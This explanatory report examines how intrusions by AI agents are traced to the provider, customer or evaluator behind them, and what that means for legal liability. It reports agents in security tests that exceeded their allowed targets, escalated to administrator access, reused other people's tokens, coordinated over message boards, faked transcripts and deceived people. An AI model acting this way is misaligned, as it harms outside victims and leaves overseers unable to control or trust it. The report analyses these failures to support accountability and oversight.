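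A private task is better evidence of an agent's source than a public one. Few outsiders could have reproduced the wiki agents' five timed questions before September, so a second site with the same questions in the same order would probably have had the same source.

### Addresses, server names and agents that called themselves Claude

Investigators of an ordinary break-in usually start with the internet addresses in the victim's log, but these have been less useful for tracing AI agents. Reuters found that some of the activity came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud that OpenAI sometimes uses but that many other organisations use too. The cloud region, meaning the data centre's location, does little to narrow this down, because customers can rent machines in a distant region as easily as in a nearby one.

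An address may also belong to an intermediary. Agents on the German wiki posted from Amazon and DigitalOcean clouds and through Tor, a network that hides its users' addresses. A website that agents reached through urlquery.net would have logged the addresses of urlquery's machines, and the request would have looked like a security scan. At Hugging Face, the trail led to an application on a cloud unrelated to OpenAI.

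Traffic sometimes contains details specific to one company, such as the name of an internal server. A stranger is unlikely to guess such a name, but may copy it once it has leaked. The name may also identify the company that ran an agent but not the one that made its model, as happened with a group of agents in China.

Between 28 September and 8 October 2026, these agents made more than 2,600 attempts to extract data from Amap, a map service owned by Alibaba. *We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, 2026) traced them to Tencent's cloud. Tencent rents that cloud to others, so this alone could not show who ran the agents. The researchers also found a proxy, a machine that passes on other machines' web traffic, whose name began with "hysandbox". Downing (2026), in *AI agent fleet likely from Chinese firm Tencent pulled data*, reported that the name pointed to Hunyuan, Tencent's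 own AI models. However, some of the agents labelled their work "claude", the name of Anthropic's models.

Eicher and colleagues thought the Claude labels were probably mistaken. Models do misidentify themselves. A model trained on text written by another company's model can pick up that model's name, and an agent may repeat a name it found in its instructions or on a web page.

The researchers hid a message on their own website for agents to find, and an agent wrote back that it was running in a "Tencent hysandbox". The agent may have been repeating what it had read, since the agents had apparently discovered the researchers' preliminary report a few days earlier, and Downing's article about the proxy had appeared that same day.

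The Straits Times' *China's Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* (2026) reported that on 16 October Tencent accepted that the agents had been working for it, but said they had been evaluating third-party models. Tencent said the activity had not come from Hunyuan models. If this is accurate, the proxy led to the right operator but not to the model responsible. Tencent's account also makes the Claude labels somewhat harder to dismiss, since Claude could have been among the models it was testing.

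The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) provides a clearer example, because it both ran the agents and published the results. AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations on the internet. Agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, and agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. A victim who somehow recognised the model would have complained to Anthropic or OpenAI, although a British government body had designed and started the test.

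### How far several clues add up

Investigators seldom rely on a single clue, and several weak clues can together make a strong case. Suppose Marlow, the invented dental wholesaler, has to trace its break-in without an admission from the AI company Orrin. Before looking at any clues, Marlow's investigator puts the odds that Orrin's agents did it at 1 to 20, a probability of just under 5%.

Each clue changes the odds by its likelihood ratio. This is the probability of seeing the clue if Orrin's agents were responsible, divided by the probability of seeing it if someone else was. The investigator has three clues:

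- The intruder put Orrin's name in its file names. She would expect this in 50% of attacks by Orrin's agents and 10% of attacks by others, a ratio of 5.
- The traffic came from a cloud that Orrin uses. She would expect this in 80% and 40% of attacks, a ratio of 2.
- The intruder was researching a question that Orrin's agents had pursued elsewhere. She would expect this in 60% and 6% of attacks, a ratio of 10.

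If the clues are independent, she can multiply the ratios:

1/20 × 5 × 2 × 10 = 5

The odds are now 5 to 1 that Orrin's agents did it, a probability of about 83%. That result depends heavily on her starting odds, which are partly a guess. If she had started at 1 to 100, the same clues would have given only even odds.

The investigator can multiply the ratios only if, whoever the culprit is, one clue does not make another more likely. Suppose the main alternative suspect is a company that trained its own model on Orrin's outputs and tests it on the same questions. Its agents would tend to use Orrin's name and to research Orrin's questions. The question still turns up in only 6% of all attacks by others, but in, say, 30% of those that carry Orrin's name. Once the investigator has counted the name, the question has a ratio of only 60 to 30, or 2, and the final odds fall to even.

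| How often the question turns up in others' attacks that carry Orrin's name | Ratio for the question | Final odds | Probability that it was Orrin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% (independent clues) | 10 | 5 to 1 | 83% |
| 30% | 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 60% | 1 | 1 to 2 | 33% |

The table assumes that the question appears in 60% of attacks by Orrin's own agents, whether or not the name also appears. In the last row, the question adds no evidence because others who use Orrin's name research it just as often as Orrin's agents do.

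The RubyGems evidence should be discounted in the same way. An agent that believes it belongs to OpenAI, rightly or wrongly, could easily put "oai" in package names and the author field and "openai" in an email address, so these three clues together deserve little more weight than one. The council documents are more valuable as a second clue because a forger or a confused model would have had no particular reason to collect them.

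Even with a very strong case against Orrin, Marlow could not tell whether the agent was working for Orrin or for a customer. Orrin's own runs and its customers' runs use the same models on the same machines, so a clue such as the cloud address or the company's name is about equally likely in either. If the investigator initially thought that nine in ten attacks by Orrin's agents would come from customers' runs, these clues give her no reason to change that estimate. Her 83% probability that the agent ran at Orrin then splits into 75% for a customer's run and about 8% for one of Orrin's own.

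Some of the real clues seem to be better evidence that the provider ran the agents itself, but they don't rule out a customer. Von Arx and colleagues called the wiki agents internal, and a timed series of questions does look like a company testing its own model. But customers test agents too, including the security researcher whose agent broke into WorkOS. The visits from OpenAI's addresses and their sudden stop would also look the same from outside if OpenAI had closed an abusive customer's account.

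Von Arx and colleagues were right about the wiki agents but could not tell whether the run was for training or testing. Willison referred to models in training, while Fortune (2026) called the tasks evaluations.

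## Finding who started the run: provider records and agent identifiers

Only OpenAI could look up whether the wiki agents were in training or under test. Tracing a run to its source depends on the provider's internal records, which have to link a connection leaving its network to one agent, and that agent to whoever or whatever started it.

### From a connection to the job behind it

Suppose Marlow, the invented dental wholesaler, sends the AI company Orrin an internet address and a time from its server log, and Orrin wants to help. Orrin's staff have five things to look up:

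1. which internal machine made the connection, from the log of the gateway between Orrin's network and the internet
2. which sandbox on that machine was using the network at that moment
3. which run the sandbox belonged to, and where its transcript is
4. which credential started the run, such as a customer's access key or an employee's login
5. who or what holds that credential: a customer account, an employee or a scheduled job

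With good records this might take minutes, but every step can fail.

Tracing a request to one agent is hard from the first step when agents share a machine. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through an internal package server, so outside websites received requests from the server's address instead of the agent's. It would also have been hard to tell the agents apart in the server's own log, because OpenAI had given many research workloads the same login. Its technical report lists "insufficient attribution or visibility into a model's network actions" among the risks that OpenAI designed its sandbox controls to address. OpenAI removed the shared login from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, after agents had used it to gain administrator rights. On 9 July, agents obtained year-long anonymous access tokens from the rebuilt server.

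Logs may also be deleted before an attack is traced to the provider. The flood of packages at RubyGems began on 11 May, and the researchers who tied it to OpenAI published their analysis 123 days later. A provider that deleted its gateway logs after 90 days would have lost the relevant ones in early August. If it still had the transcripts, it could search them for the victim's name, but such searches can miss a lot, as OpenAI discovered that summer.

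A credential can lead investigators to the wrong run. On 19 July, agents in a new evaluation found signing keys that earlier agents had left in readable storage, and used them to make themselves administrators of the package server. Anyone who traced only the keys would have identified the earlier agents' run, which used a different internal model. The next day, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created for themselves.

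Correctly identifying who started an agent can still mislead, because the agent may later take direction from another source. Wijk and colleagues estimate that one agent on the July message board sent about a tenth of all work assignments while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with that agent. A job record would show the hacking task OpenAI gave each agent at launch, but not the new task it later picked up from the board.

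This made little difference to run attribution in July because the leaders and followers were all OpenAI's own runs. It would matter at Orrin if customers' agents and test agents could read the same board. A customer's agent might then attack Marlow because a test agent suggested it, and Orrin's records would point to the customer.

Investigators also can't rely on the names agents give themselves. The agents on OpenAI's board chose their own names, and one reused most of the name of the agent that had founded the board. Wijk and colleagues at first thought the word the two names shared referred to a stage in a project, and learned on their third visit that it was a name.

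Finally, someone has to ask who started the run. Around 26 May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI could connect suspicious traffic to an evaluation when it tried, as it did after the alert of 27 June. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet appreciate what the communication between agents meant.

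### What a missing account can mean

If Orrin searches its customer records for the run that attacked Marlow and finds no account, the most obvious explanation is that the run was Orrin's own. Several other explanations would also leave Orrin with no customer to name, or with the wrong one.

| Explanation | What would confirm it | What would exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Own run | A transcript that matches Marlow's log, with a job record showing that staff or a scheduler started it | Complete job records with no matching run |
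| Outside evaluator | An access agreement, and the evaluator's own logs of the attack | Complete evaluator logs with no matching run |
| Use without logging in | A matching session with no login | Proof that the product gives tools only to users who log in |
| Deleted account | A payment record, backup or deletion entry tied to the run | Usage records that survive deletion and contain no such run |
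| Stolen account | Logins from unfamiliar devices, and an owner who can show they were not involved | Evidence that the owner started the run |
| Resold access | The reseller's sales records, or one account serving many unrelated users | Evidence that the account holder started the run |
| Missing logs | A gap in the logs, or a deletion schedule that covers the date | Unbroken logs for the whole period |

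The search may well lead to a stolen or resold account, in which case Orrin has the name on the account but not the name of the person behind the attack. Use without logging in seems the least likely explanation for an attack lasting days, because somebody has to pay for the computing.

An outside evaluator's run may leave no trace in the provider's network logs. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the UK institute tests models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. AISI learned of its agents' attacks after detecting "unusual data transfers" leaving its own systems on 28 July, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. This suggests that the agents' tools ran on AISI's side. If so, Anthropic and OpenAI supplied the models but did not make the connections to the victims, and they would have had to search the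 text of AISI's sessions rather than their own network logs.

A missing account is stronger evidence that the provider started the run itself when the provider's records are more complete. Marlow's investigator assumed that nine in ten attacks by Orrin's agents come from customers' runs, so out of 1,000 attacks, 900 come from customers' runs and 100 from Orrin's own. Suppose Orrin can match 95% of customers' runs to an account, and its own runs never match one. Then 45 customer attacks and all 100 of Orrin's show no account, so the probability that an attack without an account came from Orrin's own run is 100 in 145, or 69%. If Orrin's logs are patchy and it can match only 60% of customers' runs, 360 customer attacks show no account, and the probability drops to 100 in 460, or 22%.

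The nine-in-ten figure is invented, and the provider's own runs and evaluations may deserve a larger share. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations that summer. Most got in by basic means, including reusing exposed credentials.

Finding an account does not prove that a customer started the run either. An engineer at Orrin could test an agent through an ordinary account, perhaps because it is quicker than asking for research access. Orrin should have a record of its staff or systems starting a run before calling it its own, and evidence that a customer started it before calling it the customer's.

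### When there is an account to ban

Anthropic had such evidence in 2025, when it investigated a group that it linked to the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about thirty organisations and got into a few of them. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, spent about ten days working out its extent, and banned the accounts as it found them. It published its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, that November.

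ISACA's *AI driven ransomware fuels rise in new cyberthreat groups* reports that the agents did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at four to six decision points in each intrusion. The operators had to return to their sessions to make those decisions, which gave Anthropic a continuing link between the attacks and the accounts. The transcripts alone could have made parts of the operation look authorised, because the group had told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm on defensive tests.

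Anthropic could ban the accounts without knowing who was using them, but it needed further evidence to name the group. Outsiders have to take the link to China largely on trust, because the report did not include internet addresses or similar traces they could check.

OpenAI had no account to close. On 20 July the company blocked ExploitGym from running, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down every workload using that family of research models. They then found another version of the model still in use and shut it down on 29 July. Even during the emergency, OpenAI evidently lacked a complete list of where its research models were running.

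Resold access falls between these cases. An API lets a customer's software use a model directly, and a reseller passes that access on to other people. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) drew attention to illegal resale on 24 November 2026 in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as attributing the lower cost of attacks to hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

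If an attacker buys access from a reseller, the provider can find and ban the account, but it belongs to the reseller or to someone whose access the reseller stole. The attacker can then buy access elsewhere. An attacker who runs an open model on their own computer has no account with any provider, so every provider could search complete records and truthfully report finding nothing.

### What OpenAI let outsiders check

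Wijk and colleagues saw much more of OpenAI's records on the Hugging Face attack than the public has. They spent six days on site over three visits of about two days each, and the evidence changed considerably between visits.

The investigators began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They asked for more and received about 200 others, along with the full message board. OpenAI had found these transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. To see what the search had missed, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, but the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI traced six with a more detailed search. It then repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts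 covered roughly 30% of the activity.

Even a perfect reading of those 285 transcripts would therefore have missed most of the attack. In mid-August OpenAI ran a simpler search for agents that had used the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and another six to a likely author. They concluded that their set included the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. The sample supports that as a best estimate, but with one message in 100 untraced, the true share missing could be nearly 5%.

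Some of those agents' transcripts were incomplete because sandbox crashes erased both the agent's recent memory and the matching part of its transcript. One agent later found its own messages and reasoned that it could not remember sending them. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues estimated these from moments when an agent learned the time, and tested their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Such estimates are good enough for a history of the attack, but they make it harder to match an action to one line in a victim's log.

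The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or query the research model, to which OpenAI had restricted access. The investigation did not cover the training runs in May or any targets that did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face.

When OpenAI reviewed the investigators' report, it allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version, and cut some context about how it had trained and used the research model. The investigators say that, apart from the cuts they mark, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

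The AI agents that did most of the reading for Wijk and colleagues ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. Those agents left a large amount of data out of one early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. One agent's summary of an attempt to slip a malicious change into Hugging Face's code did not make clear that the change was malicious. The investigators had a second agent review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents on the board had approved the change. The investigators caught no outright lies but are not confident they would have noticed any.

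They took no payment from OpenAI but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to its models for the analysis. They also acknowledge that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

The broad findings probably hold despite these limitations, because hundreds of transcripts show much the same thing. A rare exception, such as a single agent acting on a person's instructions, would be easier to miss. The investigation found that all or nearly all of the agents had started with ExploitGym tasks, but it did not take the last step in attributing the runs, which is identifying who launched or approved them. That question was not among the seven that OpenAI had agreed to.

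### Proof when the suspect keeps the records

A victim without that kind of access may have to rely on the provider's admission. Courts and journalists tend to believe admissions because they usually harm the speaker's interests. Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators wondered whether Anthropic's and OpenAI's disclosures were instead a stunt to show off powerful products. Anyone who applies that theory to the Hugging Face attack has to explain why Hugging Face independently held traces of OpenAI's server. But a provider can truthfully admit that the agent was its own and still be selective about who started the run.

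Marlow could do better by adapting the investigators' sampling test. Wijk and colleagues drew their messages from a board that OpenAI controlled, but Marlow can sample from its own log. It could pick 100 events at random, give Orrin the times but withhold details such as file names, and ask for the matching action in a transcript. If Orrin's transcripts covered less than 97% of the attack, the chance of matching all 100 events would be under 5%. Withholding details would make it hard to write a convincing transcript after the fact.

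A successful match would show that Orrin had the right transcripts, but not who started the runs. For a customer's run, evidence may exist outside Orrin, such as bank payment records or the customer's own files. Orrin's own runs have no paying customer, so Orrin may hold nearly all the evidence of who started them.

The transcripts need checking too. Agents at OpenAI ran small tests of falsification in which they made transcripts show one command while the computer ran another. The investigators' search for such cases missed some that they knew about. A network log that the agents cannot access is the natural check, because a false command in a transcript will not match the outgoing connections in the log.

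Orrin could also make its logs hard to alter undetected. Every hour it would compute a short digital fingerprint of the log and deposit it with an outside party. If someone later changed an entry, the log would no longer match the deposited fingerprint. This would have helped at OpenAI, where agents gained administrator control over the message board's server by 19 July and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, but cannot rule it out. A fingerprint from 13 July could have shown whether entries up to that date had been altered, but not whether they were accurate when the system first wrote them.

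Chan, Ezell and colleagues made a broader case for such records in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), which proposes activity logs, real-time monitoring and agent identifiers. OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring. Software now examines agents' reasoning and actions during training and evaluations of the company's most advanced models, and severe alerts page staff at any hour. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The company is also building a tool to find and stop evaluations by workload, agent or task. This tool would also help with run attribution, since stopping all runs of a certain kind requires a list of them.

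### Signed requests, agent IDs and delegation

Agent identifiers would put some of this information into the traffic, where a victim could read it without the provider's help. Staufer and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 only 7 of 30 agents had a stable label and a published range of internet addresses that a website could check it against. Another six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers on home or local connections, and only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests.

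To sign an agent's requests, the provider creates a pair of digital keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. When the agent requests a web page, the provider's software uses the private key to sign parts of the request, such as the site's name and the time. The site then fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature. Someone who copies the agent's label cannot produce the signature without the private key. A project called Web Bot Auth is turning this method into a common standard for bots and agents at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet.

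Request signing would have done little for Hugging Face. The provider's software signs requests that leave by the approved route, and OpenAI's test agents had no approved route to the public internet. They went out through a package server, a stranger's machine at Modal and public screenshot services, none of which would have added OpenAI's signature. A missing signature means little as long as most legitimate traffic is also unsigned. Even a valid signature would normally identify only the provider, since one company can use the same key for its customers' runs and its own.

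Chan, Kolt and colleagues address that last problem in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). They propose giving each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, an ID linked to information that others can look up. One of their examples is an investigator who does not know whom to investigate after an incident. If Marlow's log contained such an ID, Orrin could find the run directly, and perhaps Marlow could check for itself whether a customer was involved.

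An agent in an offline test has no obvious need for an ID that outsiders can read, so the provider may never issue one. Even if the provider does, an agent that has left its sandbox can omit the ID or use someone else's, much as the agents at Hugging Face used other people's access tokens.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on permission. Its design extends the systems behind "sign in with" buttons on websites and uses three digital documents. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and the third records that the user has authorised the agent to act within stated limits. A website checks all three before letting the agent in. It can refuse anything outside the limits, and it keeps a record of who delegated what.

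When a provider starts a run itself, an employee or a company system would take the user's place, and the authorisation for an ExploitGym agent might cover only the test target. Hugging Face could have turned that agent away if it had required such a document from every visitor. But it also accepts ordinary access tokens, and the agents had found 14 of them. To close that gap, a site would have to refuse any credential that works for whoever holds it, including those its human users rely on. Even then, an agent could get in through a flaw in the site's software.

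Standards bodies are still working on the basics of identifying AI agents. In early 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for comments on how organisations should identify agents and control what they may access. This kind of work mostly concerns agents that companies deploy on purpose and want other systems to recognise. A provider's own run that departs from its task is a harder case, because nobody planned for it to contact an outside system.

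An identifier is more likely to survive if the agent never handles it. Orrin could assign a number to every run when it starts, whether for a customer or for a test, and have the gateway record that number beside each outgoing connection. Marlow would not see the number, but Orrin could no longer say it did not know which run was responsible. The gateway would have to be protected from tampering by the agents, and shared services would have to pass the run number along. If the agents moved to an outside machine, as they did at Modal, the gateway would show only the connection to that machine, and investigators would need the machine's logs to trace the activity from there.

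The main objection to all these schemes is privacy. An ID that tracks an agent across sites also tracks the person it works for. Websites could link a user's medical questions to their shopping, and a government could demand the records. Long-lived logs create a similar risk because thieves can steal them and courts can order companies to produce them. Chan, Ezell and colleagues discuss the loss of privacy and the power such records would give the companies holding them as drawbacks of their own proposals.

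A provider can reduce the privacy risk by using a different random number for each run and revealing which customer is behind it only when the law requires. It can also keep the log of which run made which connection longer than the transcript, so that the content of customers' conversations need not stay on file for years. That log would still show which sites a customer's agent visited, so some privacy risk remains. The privacy objection is weakest for a provider's own runs, which involve no customer. A provider could label and log all of its own tests without collecting anything new about its users.

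## Who operated, controlled or benefited from the agent

Suppose Orrin's records are complete, and Marlow learns which agent copied its customer database and which job started that agent. Marlow still has to connect the copying to someone it can sue. It helps to ask who operated, controlled or benefited from the agent. The operator is whoever started and hosted the run. The controller is whoever could set the agent's limits and stop it. The beneficiary is whoever stood to gain from the run.

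If Orrin was testing its own model on its own machines, it probably operated, controlled and benefited from the agent. If a customer or an outside evaluator was involved, different parties can hold these roles, and who holds each one may depend on which body of law a court applies.

### The law behind the tests

Control is central to agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others. An employee is someone whose employer has the right to direct how they work. An employer who has this right but never checks on the staff is still their employer. An independent contractor chooses its own methods, so the client is usually not liable for the contractor's wrongs.

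Employers are liable only for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, but an employee can disobey orders and still be doing the job. In Limpus v London General Omnibus Company, an English case of 1862, a bus driver pulled across the path of a rival's bus despite written orders from his employer not to. The company was liable because he was trying to win passengers for it. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable when an auditor with a grudge against it put the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues online, because pursuing that grudge was not part of his job.

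Some courts have relied more on enterprise risk, the idea that a business should bear the harms typical of its activities. In Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States (1968), a drunken sailor returning to his Coast Guard ship opened the valves of the floating dock that held it, and part of the dock sank. An American appeals court held the government liable even though the sailor was not trying to serve the Coast Guard, because damage by returning crew is a normal risk of keeping a crewed ship in someone else's dock. This reasoning favors suing the operator, who chose to carry on the activity.

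Benefit matters most when a court orders a wrongdoer to give up its gains, which can exceed the victim's loss. Courts rarely make such orders for carelessness. They usually reserve them for deliberate wrongs and certain other wrongs, such as misuse of confidential information. Regulators have used a similar remedy against AI developers. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete face-recognition models it had built from users' photos.

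### A tool, an employee or nobody's act

Lawyers have mostly treated software as a tool. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law, an unofficial but influential summary, classes a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, even if the program malfunctions unexpectedly. On this view Orrin copied Marlow's database, much as if an engineer had typed the commands. The argument is especially persuasive for a hacking test, because people chose the model, reduced its safeguards and told it to break into something. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) quotes a commentator who called the July attacks "human hubris, not rogue AI" for this reason.

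But owning a tool doesn't mean intending everything it does. If a parked car rolls into a fence, the owner hasn't driven into it, and a court would ask whether the owner had set the brake. Orrin could likewise accept that the agent was its tool but deny intending to enter Marlow's systems. Marlow would then have to prove carelessness, and a prosecutor would have a harder time because prosecutors usually have to prove intent.

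An employee may be a better comparison for an agent that receives a goal and picks its own methods. OpenAI had told its agents to use only the weakness specified in each task, much as the omnibus company had told its drivers to leave other buses alone. The agents attacked Hugging Face anyway because they were trying to pass OpenAI's test. After similar incidents with its own models, Anthropic (2026) reported that they "never deviated from attempting to solve the exercises they were given". Anthropic meant this to show that the misbehavior was limited, but under employer liability it would count against the company, because a worker who breaks the rules to finish a job is still acting within the scope of employment.

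Employer liability requires the employee to have committed a legal wrong, which an AI agent can't do because it has no legal duties. Even if lawmakers removed that obstacle, it would be hard to decide which acts fell outside an agent's job. Morrisons escaped liability because its auditor was acting on a private grudge. An agent has no private life, so nearly everything it does could count as work for which its employer is liable.

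A company might reply that some harms are nobody's act, and that people suffer many losses for which no one is liable. It could add that making it pay for something it forbade, guarded against and could not have foreseen would not make it more careful. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's exception for acts of an unforeseeable kind leaves room for this argument. AISI wrote that its own test agents misbehaved in July "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate".

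However, courts generally ask whether a harm of that kind was foreseeable, and a company that sets an agent to break into computers can foresee a break-in, even if the agent's methods may be surprising. The argument also gets weaker over time. Before the incidents came to light, Anthropic had described milder forms of the same reckless behavior in its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. After 21 July 2026, every provider knew what had happened at Hugging Face. If the attack counts as nobody's act, the victim bears the loss, despite having had no say in the test and gained nothing from it.

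Treating the agent as a tool fits existing law best, as long as fault is decided separately. Courts don't have to pretend that software can owe duties, and a company can still argue that it took reasonable care.

### What AB 316 removes and what it keeps

California's AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, rules out the simplest form of the claim that nobody is responsible for an agent's act. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) announced the bill's signing in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

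AB 316 covers any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Orrin would be covered as both developer and user in its own test. A customer who had started the run would also be covered, as would a company that had retrained Orrin's model for its own product. A cloud host that only rented out the machines might not be covered. The law concerns claims by plaintiffs, so it doesn't restrict the defence in a criminal trial.

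None of these defendants may argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The ban was largely a precaution. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an earlier draft, found no case in which the argument had succeeded and gave only one example of an attempt. In that case, Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline called the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", but a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars.

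Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the draft because they feared it would keep out evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The California Legislature (2025) records amendments in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained. The final text expressly preserves evidence on all three subjects. Orrin could therefore still argue that:

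- another intruder took the data, or the data had leaked earlier (causation)
- a reasonable company would not have expected an attack of this kind (foreseeability)
- a contractor left the test network open, or Marlow left a password on a public page (the fault of others)

AB 316 does not create liability, so Marlow still needs a separate legal ground, such as negligence. CITED, a technology-policy group that supported the bill, told the Senate committee that the bill would not ease the plaintiff's burden of proof. Baker Botts goes further than the text when it writes that accountability "shifts to those who built, modified, or deployed" the system, because a developer that has lost one defense can still win if it was careful.

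Plaintiffs have already cited AB 316 against OpenAI, and courts will have to decide how far its ban extends. The law bars Orrin from arguing that it is not responsible because the agent acted alone. It does allow evidence about foreseeability, such as evidence that no engineer could have predicted what the agent would do. A good lawyer can present much of the barred argument as evidence of this kind. In practice, a company may have to explain what it knew and what precautions it took, because it can no longer rely on the agent's autonomy alone.

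### A provider's own run and a customer's run

The three tests give the clearest result for the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI started the agents, hosted them and set their safeguards. The agents later ran commands on a machine at Modal that OpenAI did not control, but the models directing those commands still ran at OpenAI, so the company could have stopped them there.

In employment law, the right to control is enough, so OpenAI could not successfully object that it had no real control over agents it did not know were attacking anyone. That objection carries more weight in a negligence case, where OpenAI could argue that it had no reason to intervene. Even then, OpenAI would need to explain why it ran this test without monitoring the agents' reasoning.

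A provider's own run can also fall outside its business. If an Orrin engineer secretly aimed a test agent at a former employer, Orrin would be in much the same position as Morrisons. The engineer would have committed the wrong, and Orrin could argue that pursuing a private grudge was not part of the job. Marlow could still claim that Orrin was careless in letting one person start such a run.

With a customer's agent, the customer chooses the task while the provider hosts the model, sets its general limits and can shut it down. The English case Mersey Docks v Coggins & Griffith (1947) suggests how to divide responsibility. A harbour authority had hired out a crane with its driver, who carelessly injured someone. The authority remained liable because the hirer could tell the driver what to lift but not how to work the crane.

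By analogy, a customer who orders an attack is responsible for choosing the target. If the customer asks for a list of dental suppliers and the agent breaks into Marlow to get it, the fault lies more in how the agent worked, which Orrin largely determined. The comparison is imperfect because the crane driver, unlike the agent, was a person who could commit a wrong, and because some customers rewrite an agent's instructions and connect it to their own tools. A customer who sets up more of how the agent works should bear more of the responsibility.

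Knowing who benefited helps less here, because the customer gains the list and Orrin gains the fee. The fee alone is weak evidence that the intrusion was Orrin's act, since Orrin earns much the same whether or not the agent intrudes.

### The UK institute's test

Outside evaluators also complicate the comparison. In its July 2026 hacking test, AISI spread 122 runs across seven models and two simulated networks, and only two of the models took unsanctioned actions.

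| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These figures are weaker evidence about the models than they seem, because most of the cases came from one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent and the runs were not independent. That agent left accounts and instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub, which later agents found and used. According to OpenAI (2026), the GPT-5.6 Sol agent reused a GitHub access token that another company's agent had left in public. The other company's agent was almost certainly running on Mythos 5, since AISI attributed every other unsanctioned action to that model.

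AISI was the operator. It wrote the task, ran the agents in its own research environment and deliberately gave them internet access so they could download tools. It also had the most direct control, and ended every run within an hour of the security alert. Cai's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* reported that the agents' makers had supplied the models under voluntary agreements.

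Whether the agents disobeyed AISI or exploited a gap it had left depends partly on their instructions. Cai reported that both of the OpenAI agent's actions involved internet use that the prompt had forbidden. But according to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but didn't explain how they could use the open internet. AISI adds that some prompts contained a mistake that made the agents believe the task had no permitted solution. Agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed, so the mistake can't fully explain their behavior.

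UK AISI seems to accept the operator's responsibility. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that test environments must prevent harm regardless of how the models behave. AISI is part of a British government department, and under the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 a claimant can sue the government for its employees' civil wrongs much as they could sue any other employer. A claim might bring little compensation, however, because AISI found no real-world harm.

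Anthropic had no part in starting these runs, but it had trained Mythos 5, the model that caused most of the trouble. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar results, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

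A claimant could use such findings against Anthropic, and AISI could use them to argue that Anthropic, as the model's maker, shares the blame. Anthropic would reply that AISI had asked for a model without its usual filters and connected it to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) points out that both conditions were deliberate. The reply is fair about the filters, but AISI had not asked for a model that would deceive real people to finish a task.

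### Who ran Anthropic's tests

On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's admission and found break-ins in six of them.

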